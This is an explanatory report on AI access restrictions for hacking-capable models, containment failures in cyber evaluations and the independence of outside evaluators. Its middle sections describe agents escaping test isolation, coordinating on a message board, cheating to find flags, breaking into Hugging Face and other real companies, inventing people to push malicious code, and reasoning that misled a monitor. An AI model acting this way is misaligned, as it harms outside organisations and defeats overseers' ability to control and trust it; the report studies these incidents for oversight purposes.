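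The firm also has to pay. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives the price as $20 for each million tokens the model reads and $100 for each million it writes. Some of the hacking tasks that the UK AI Security Institute studied needed a budget of 50 million tokens. At these prices, each attempt would cost at least $1,000 if all the text were new to the model, although text that it rereads can cost only a tenth as much. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 issues. The $10 million in credits would pay for about eight such searches.

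OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to help people in the programme who protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI also invites nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software to ask for subsidised access, but it doesn't promise them money or approval.

Applicants outside the United States face further obstacles. OpenAI's troubleshooting page says Daybreak is available only in some regions, and that OpenAI can't approve people elsewhere, whatever their qualifications. The Glasswing partners named in these reports are all based in the United States. A security researcher in a country that neither company serves has to rely on open-weight models, or on someone else finding the flaws in the software she uses.

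Finally, Daybreak's rules exclude most independent testing, whoever the applicant is. Members may examine only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A journalist with Blue access can use it to check her own newspaper's chatbot, but not to look for security flaws in another company's chatbot without that company's permission. A safe harbour adopted by the company might count as permission.

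### Monitoring

After OpenAI admits people, it uses automated monitoring to look for signs of misuse. It also restricts *zero data retention*, under which it doesn't keep customers' prompts or the model's answers. A customer who wants to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must first set up a separate safety system, Private Safety Processing.

Monitoring can detect some kinds of misuse that an identity check can't, such as a real security consultant attacking systems that aren't her client's. It can also make honest testers uncomfortable, because their prompts may reveal flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and OpenAI may compete with the company that makes the software. According to CyberScoop, customers can keep OpenAI from training its models on their Daybreak work, but that doesn't stop OpenAI from seeing it.

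An opinion piece in TechRadar makes a similar complaint about restricted models in general. It argues that restricted access is only "the vendor's admission process" and doesn't make a model safe to connect to a company's code and records. It advises companies to ask who else can reach the system, including the vendor's support staff and contractors. This advice is for buyers, but the public also needs to know how many people can use a dangerous model in practice.

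### People who were refused or lost access

Several applicants have described their experiences on OpenAI's community forum. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that he lost Blue access after more than a month because of a technical fault at OpenAI. OpenAI asked him to verify his identity again, then told him he was ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore his earlier result or change the new one.

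Yasser Alenezi, who looks for software flaws for rewards, couldn't get past the identity check. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, he wrote that the check kept failing and restarting when he submitted his national identity card or passport. Another user replied that registration had worked on an iPhone but caused problems on Windows and Android, so the fault may have been in the software rather than Alenezi's documents.

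The applicant in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI rejected him. He said another programme, apparently Anthropic's, had approved him instantly. The user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* got a welcome email, then lost access a day later without explanation.

Nobody has verified these posts, and people with a complaint are much more likely to write on a forum than people who got in easily. OpenAI may also have had good reasons for some refusals. But it has confirmed part of the first story. In August, OpenAI wrote on its troubleshooting page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process, removed some people's access as a result, and asked them to reapply. It apologised but did not promise to restore their access.

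The same page said that applicants could neither retry nor appeal. By November OpenAI sometimes allowed another attempt, but its support staff still couldn't overrule a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. One argument for this secrecy is that a criminal who learns which check he failed knows what to change next time. That doesn't justify refusing appeals, though, since OpenAI could show its reasons to an independent reviewer without showing them to the applicant.

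It is also hard to tell how often OpenAI turns people away. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, which suggests it has met its April goal, at least for individuals. But the number of members doesn't show how many people applied, how many OpenAI refused, or whether it refused more in some countries than in others. OpenAI could easily publish those numbers, and attackers would learn almost nothing from them.

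### Does vetting keep attackers out?

An identity check can't show what someone intends, so a criminal with a genuine passport and no convictions may pass. But OpenAI then knows his name and can give it to the police, which probably deters most people who live where the police would act on it. Someone who wants to hide his name must borrow or buy another person's identity, which takes money and effort and creates another chance of getting caught.

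Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 1% of them are attackers. A fairly loose check that accepts 90% of the honest applicants and 20% of the attackers lets in 20 attackers and refuses 990 honest people. A stricter check that accepts 70% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers lets in five attackers and refuses 2,970 honest people. The stricter check keeps out 15 more attackers but also refuses 1,980 more honest people, or 132 for each additional attacker kept out.

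These percentages are invented, but the trade-off arises whenever attackers are a small minority of applicants. Whether the stricter check is worth losing 132 testers depends on the *marginal risk*, which is the harm an attacker could do with the model beyond what he could do without it. The check is clearly right if GPT-6 Cyber would let him shut down a power station he couldn't otherwise harm, but it mostly hurts honest applicants if a free model would serve him nearly as well.

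Vetting applicants also doesn't stop people who never apply. An attacker can steal an approved user's account, which is why OpenAI requires individuals to use physical security keys. Insiders are harder to guard against. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April partly through someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, even though Anthropic had admitted only a few dozen organisations. Many employees at each of those organisations may have access, so the total number of users can be large even when the list of partners is short.

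Open-weight models are the most serious limit on what vetting can achieve. Tom's Hardware reported on an Anthropic test in which models tried to develop complete exploits for the Chrome browser. Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%), and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, succeeded in 50 (12.2%). Chance could easily explain the difference. On a second, internal Anthropic test, Mythos succeeded 6% of the time and GLM-5.3 4%. Anthropic also found that people could get around or remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

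Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has called for more regulation, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in late September. If both are right, restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start of less than six months over anyone able to run GLM-5.3. Running it well takes a lot of computing power, which will stop some attackers. Two other popular open-weight models scored zero on Anthropic's second test, so a longer head start was possible.

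A six-month head start is long enough for some defenders, such as Mozilla, which can fix a flaw and send the update to its users within weeks. It is much too short for organisations as slow as those in Cyentia Institute's study, which took more than two years to fix half of their Linux and SAP flaws. Many of them will still be exposed when attackers have a model as good as the one that found the flaws. The head start also doesn't help people who never got access in that time, such as the maker of the clinics' booking system.

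Another drawback of restrictions is that they can push defenders towards the models that attackers use. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving American models for open-weight ones, including Chinese ones, because the safeguards hindered their work. Researchers also told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

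When Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models mistook its analysis for an attempted attack, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Some of these companies make open-weight models or sell the chips that run them, but Hugging Face's experience supports their point. A victim that has to apply for permission during an attack may get it too late.

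Vetting users still helps as long as the best closed models stay ahead, because it denies attackers the newest abilities for a while, and defenders can use that time. OpenAI's restricted models keep improving. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, released three months earlier.

But companies should loosen a restriction as the advantage it protects disappears. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April, no known open-weight model could match it. Now that GLM-5.3 comes close, refusing a qualified researcher access to Mythos does much less to stop attackers but still deprives her of a useful tool. Neither company has promised to review its restrictions when open-weight models catch up. They could compare each restricted model with the best open-weight ones every few months,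 and let more people apply for it once the gap has closed.

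## Can a safety test itself do harm?

When a researcher tests a chatbot by asking for medical advice, the worst result is a bad answer on her own screen. Testing an AI agent carries more risk because the tester has to let it run programs, open files and send messages. Testers rely on *containment*, the technical barriers that keep the system from reaching computers and people outside the test. In 2026 containment failed several times, and agents broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

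Most of these tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises. The tester sets up a network for a made-up company, hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of its computers, and tells the agent to break in and find it. Testers usually use a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so other people's safety depends mainly on keeping the agent inside the test network.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

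In July, OpenAI ran several models on the hacking test ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions through a service that supplied them with software. METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board.

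Some agents looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

The test's design contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the flag by cheating but kept attacking for days, because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. Other agents saw the messages and refused to take part.

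OpenAI missed several chances to stop the test. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing before it understood what the agents had been doing. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in.

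OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim may be a little generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it effectively, and nobody did in June.

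### Irregular and its customers

Irregular, a security-testing company with offices in Israel and the United States, built or ran the hacking tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into three organisations' systems.

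In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

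The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest of the three had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed and which had gone undetected for even longer. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

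The other companies' cases were similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched that of Irregular's fictional target. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents, quotes press reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Gemini stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

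Google knew about these break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said they didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. If other testers have applied the same standard, there have probably been more incidents than are publicly known.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in late July. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters. In ten of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

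Of the ten runs that went out of bounds, nine involved Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow.

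The agents attacked outsiders through a connection AISI had given them, without breaking out of the part of its system meant to hold them. Nobody had told them not to use the connection this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters against hacking attacked real targets.

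AISI's security staff spotted unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but AISI hadn't noticed because it relied on general security monitoring rather than a system that monitored the test itself.

### Can testers rely on a model to stop?

A containment failure would be much less dangerous if the model recognised a real company and left it alone. Anthropic was fairly hopeful about this in July. It thought its models had attacked real systems mostly because the instructions had misled them, and noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself.

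By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

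Newer models do better, but testers still can't depend on them. In a simulated exercise that had no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what the models would do on the real internet.

Monitoring can fail for a similar reason. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Testers would be unwise to depend on either alone.

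### A few large testers, or anyone with good containment?

One conclusion from these incidents is that only a few well-equipped organisations should test agents for hacking. OpenAI has far more security staff than a university department, and its agents still got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that it's hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you". A small team would also have found it harder to stop all the runs within an hour and then examine every one, as AISI did.

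Leaving the internet open during a test is dangerous even for a small tester who runs only a few trials. Suppose each run of a test like AISI's has an 8% chance of an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action in 20 runs would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because AISI's runs were not independent. Some agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online.

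The opposite conclusion is that even large organizations need someone to check their containment. The failures happened at one of the largest AI companies, at a well-funded specialist and at a government institute. Most of them didn't require a sophisticated escape. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described blocking internet access as a matter of "basic control measures". Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that their test computers could reach the internet, which a careful graduate student could check.

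When a few contractors run most safety tests, one contractor's mistake can affect many companies. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular said its customers' public disclosures all came from the same underlying problem. If each company had used a different contractor, one mistake would probably have affected fewer of them.

However, these incidents do not show that small testers are safer. Large organisations run most of the tests on the most capable models, so most known failures would happen there even if small testers were more careless. They can also search hundreds of millions of records for failures, whereas a small team might miss a break-in. METR (2026), a nonprofit, said in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Testers must also keep intruders out. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen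 one of its access keys in March.

The second conclusion is more convincing when the risk is a misconfigured test, which a small team can avoid with modest effort. The first has more force when a model may be able to find unknown flaws in its containment, as OpenAI's did. Even then, requiring proof of strong containment would make more sense than requiring a large staff. Few small teams would meet that requirement, and OpenAI's tests in July should not have passed it either.

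### What companies now require of outside testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs of a problem. By the end of August it had restarted them, including those run by outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards:

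- The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for ways out, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack, and tell it not to use the internet rather than claiming that there is none.
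- A monitor watches the run continuously, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

Each of these requirements addresses something that went wrong in the summer. Checking the connection, checking that the task has a solution and writing clear instructions should cost little. Monitoring is harder for a small evaluator. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a team of three might need somebody on call overnight. Anthropic sets the same requirements for small nonprofits and large contractors, and it doesn't say in its announcement who should pay.

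The requirements also make tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. If evaluators need a connection, Anthropic says it will work with them to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. This exception is sensible, but it will probably favour evaluators with good monitoring, who may then be the only ones able to measure what a model would do with an attacker's usual resources.

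OpenAI's promises to outside testers were less detailed. On 4 August it announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of their tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a run. It also planned to consult government institutes and independent evaluators. The announcement set no final rules on these subjects and didn't mention small evaluators.

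OpenAI set firmer rules for its own tests. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If OpenAI asked the same of outside evaluators, a small team would again have trouble providing the staff.

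AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests as well. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

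The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, so better containment of outside tests would not have prevented it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught it, which is one reason some companies have since let assessors work inside them.

Small evaluators could share a secure environment, run by a public body or a nonprofit, and bring their own tests to it. They would avoid the cost of building their own, but a fault in the shared one could affect all of them, as happened with Irregular. Somebody independent would therefore need to inspect it regularly. The SC Media column also suggests that every evaluation should leave a record of the setup it used. The operator could then tell testers whether a fault discovered later had affected their runs.

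These requirements don't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. She can remove its safeguards and run it as a hacking agent without asking any company, and nobody will check her containment. Strict rules for closed models could push some small testers toward open-weight models. Free, well-documented containment software would do more to make their tests safe than rules they can avoid.

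### Tests that need no special containment

Anthropic's requirements don't apply to customers who use models with normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Most independent testing uses such models. A researcher who compares a chatbot's answers to men and women, or checks for false news and bad medical advice, only asks the model questions. She may still have to protect people's data or avoid publishing something dangerous, but a mistake in her setup won't cause the model to break into a company's systems.

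Whether a safety test can do harm depends more on what the system can do during the test than on the test's subject. Willison describes OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. They were being trained on web research, not hacking, but they were connected to real websites. Conversely, a multiple-choice test about hacking can't harm anybody's computer.

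| Test | What the AI can affect | Sensible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot for medical advice | Only its replies | Invented patients |
| Comparing answers about different groups of people | Only its replies | None beyond ordinary research ethics |
| Checking whether a chatbot reveals private data | Only its replies | Invented records where possible, and prompt deletion of any real ones |
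| Trying to make an email assistant leak files | The mailbox and files it can open | Dummy accounts that cannot send messages to outsiders |
| Having an agent hack a simulated company with its filters off | Any computer it can reach | Verified isolation, live monitoring and somebody able to stop the run |

Only the last of these needs anything like Anthropic's full list. If a government or company limited all AI testing to organisations that could meet it, Ramaswamy and colleagues might never have tested ChatGPT Health, even though their test used invented patients and put no one at risk.

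A product can move down the table when its maker gives it new abilities. Anyone can safely test a health assistant that only answers questions. If the assistant can also book appointments, a researcher who tests it with 60 invented patients might fill a real clinic's diary with fake bookings. She would need a copy that isn't connected to the clinic.

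## How independent are the evaluators that AI companies invite?

Invited evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can examine unreleased models and internal records only with the developer's permission. In exchange, they agree to keep the company's secrets, stay within a defined subject and show the company their report before they publish it. OpenAI may be able to stop an invited evaluator from publishing its findings, whereas it can only dispute an academic's study of ChatGPT.

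### The usual contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must keep confidential the contract's terms, their own work, and the output of any model that is still unreleased when they want to publish. They may use their work for non-commercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

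OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. Both are fair reasons, but the excerpt on publication doesn't limit OpenAI to them, so the company could refuse publication because a finding was embarrassing. Another, more generous excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology from confidentiality, and lifts confidentiality from everything except trade secrets after two years.

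Suppose an evaluator finds that a new OpenAI model deceives its users. If OpenAI releases the model anyway, the rule on unreleased models no longer treats its output as confidential. If OpenAI decides that the model is too risky to release but continues to use it internally, the finding stays secret. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a company's internal use of AI can also harm outsiders.

METR (2025) worked under such terms when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI had trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker might achieve with the released model. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that experiment, so METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead. METR made 17 recommendations, under OpenAI's guidelines on which ones would count as relevant. OpenAI changed its experiment in response and published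 its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it didn't adopt.

METR began its account by disclosing that OpenAI had the right to review and approve it. This gives readers a reason to be careful, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI removed anything.

These contracts haven't kept all unfavorable findings from being published. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that in February 2026 it found GPT-5.3-Codex better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, with nearly perfect scores. Apollo declined to give Anthropic any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. An evaluator that can decline to give an assessment has some independence, whatever its contract says about publication.

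### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms for a larger project in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning text. It also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. Some of this came from the company's answers to a detailed METR questionnaire. METR then prepared a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report last. The companies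 saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

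That was useful for the public to know. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which showed that agents inside a leading company could organise themselves and do harm before anyone stopped them. The attack didn't quite match METR's description of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Companies could remove or anonymise any of their unpublished information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It pushed back on relatively few redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Readers could therefore learn a good deal about the industry but much less about which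 company took the least care.

A company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. If silent withdrawal became normal, it could distort the public record. Suppose evaluators begin 30 assessments and find a serious problem in ten. If companies silently withdraw from five of those ten, the public sees 25 reports, of which five (20%) describe a serious problem, while the true share is 33%. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing every assessment when it begins, so that people would know to ask about a missing report.

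### OpenAI's November agreements

In September, Anthropic promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that he spoke of "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings.

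| Evaluator | What it will examine | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers | OpenAI approves which employees the team may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding success | Copies of the model from different stages, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Covers one training run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
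| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe | Lasts six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

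The evaluators will see far more than METR did when it reviewed gpt-oss. METR may also set its own priorities within the training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused and how that affected its conclusions. If Transluce objects to a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's managers can withhold a finding from the public, but the committee, which is supposed to oversee them, will get the full report without redactions.

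Apollo has similar rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract excerpt, which set no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

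OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, but if an evaluator discovers that OpenAI ignored its own safety rules, a delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its defence.

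### "Employee-like access"

Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed really allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where they might learn what the staff worried about.

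The limits on conversations may matter most. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that her manager had dismissed an alert about an agent would have to let the company know she was talking to the evaluators, and many people in her position would say nothing.

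Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. There is a case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers still won't know what the employee said.

The evaluations' narrow scope is another problem. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something smaller. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap because management failures, such as letting the test continue after the alert in June, contributed to the attack on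 Hugging Face.

Mother Jones went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what evaluators examine. Its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed, but the evaluators' own descriptions of their terms support much of the criticism.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

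Starting with a small trial is reasonable, especially after a year of leaks and break-ins. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap very well, since "employee-like" is a fairly clear standard. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI could have adopted that as its goal and explained which parts it wasn't ready to offer.

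Anthropic's pledge came first and promised similar access, so it raises the same questions about private conversations, internal messages and publication. Anthropic did have some experience of closer work with outsiders, as one of its employees had initiated an embedded red-teaming exercise with METR. The exercise was separate from the Frontier Risk Report, but METR included some of the findings in that report. A single exercise is weaker evidence than a lasting arrangement with published terms, and the two companies' programmes should be compared on what evaluators can do rather than on what the chief executives promised.

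*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what a fuller programme might look like. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or the team responsible for the system under test. They could attack the company's safety systems, question staff directly, and read incident logs and records of agents' actions. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. By comparison, six weeks is enough to examine a set of tests but not to see how a company behaves over several releases.

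### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Both said OpenAI had linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

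Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

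OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It declined to discuss the details. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting, from unnamed sources, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

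The two accounts are at least partly compatible. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have told METR something he wasn't supposed to. Without the evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether he did, or whether dismissal was fair. An independent reviewer could examine OpenAI's evidence in private and publish only a conclusion, which would protect the company's secrets and the three researchers' reputations.

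The dismissals could make outside evaluation less effective, whatever the reason for them. In the letter, the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid. An employee who thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator may get her fired will probably say as little as possible, even if she is on the approved list. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down exactly what staff may share with each evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

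KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI chose METR as one of its four evaluators in November. But it gave METR a narrower task than it had proposed. All three former employees criticised the new agreements, and Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

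### Money, access and a very small field

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the payment. Transluce, for example, is taking none for its work inside OpenAI, although OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and office space.

A rule that payment can't depend on results prevents the crudest kind of influence, but an evaluator may still worry that the company won't hire it again. If much of an evaluator's income comes from one developer, a harsh report could force it to lay off staff. Taking no money removes this worry, so evaluators who can afford to refuse payment should probably do so. However, this approach favours organisations with rich donors.

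Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs access. METR said it had challenged so few redactions in the Frontier Risk Report because of its working relationships with the companies. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses access to one company loses a large share of the models it exists to study. The company can usually find another evaluator or do without one.

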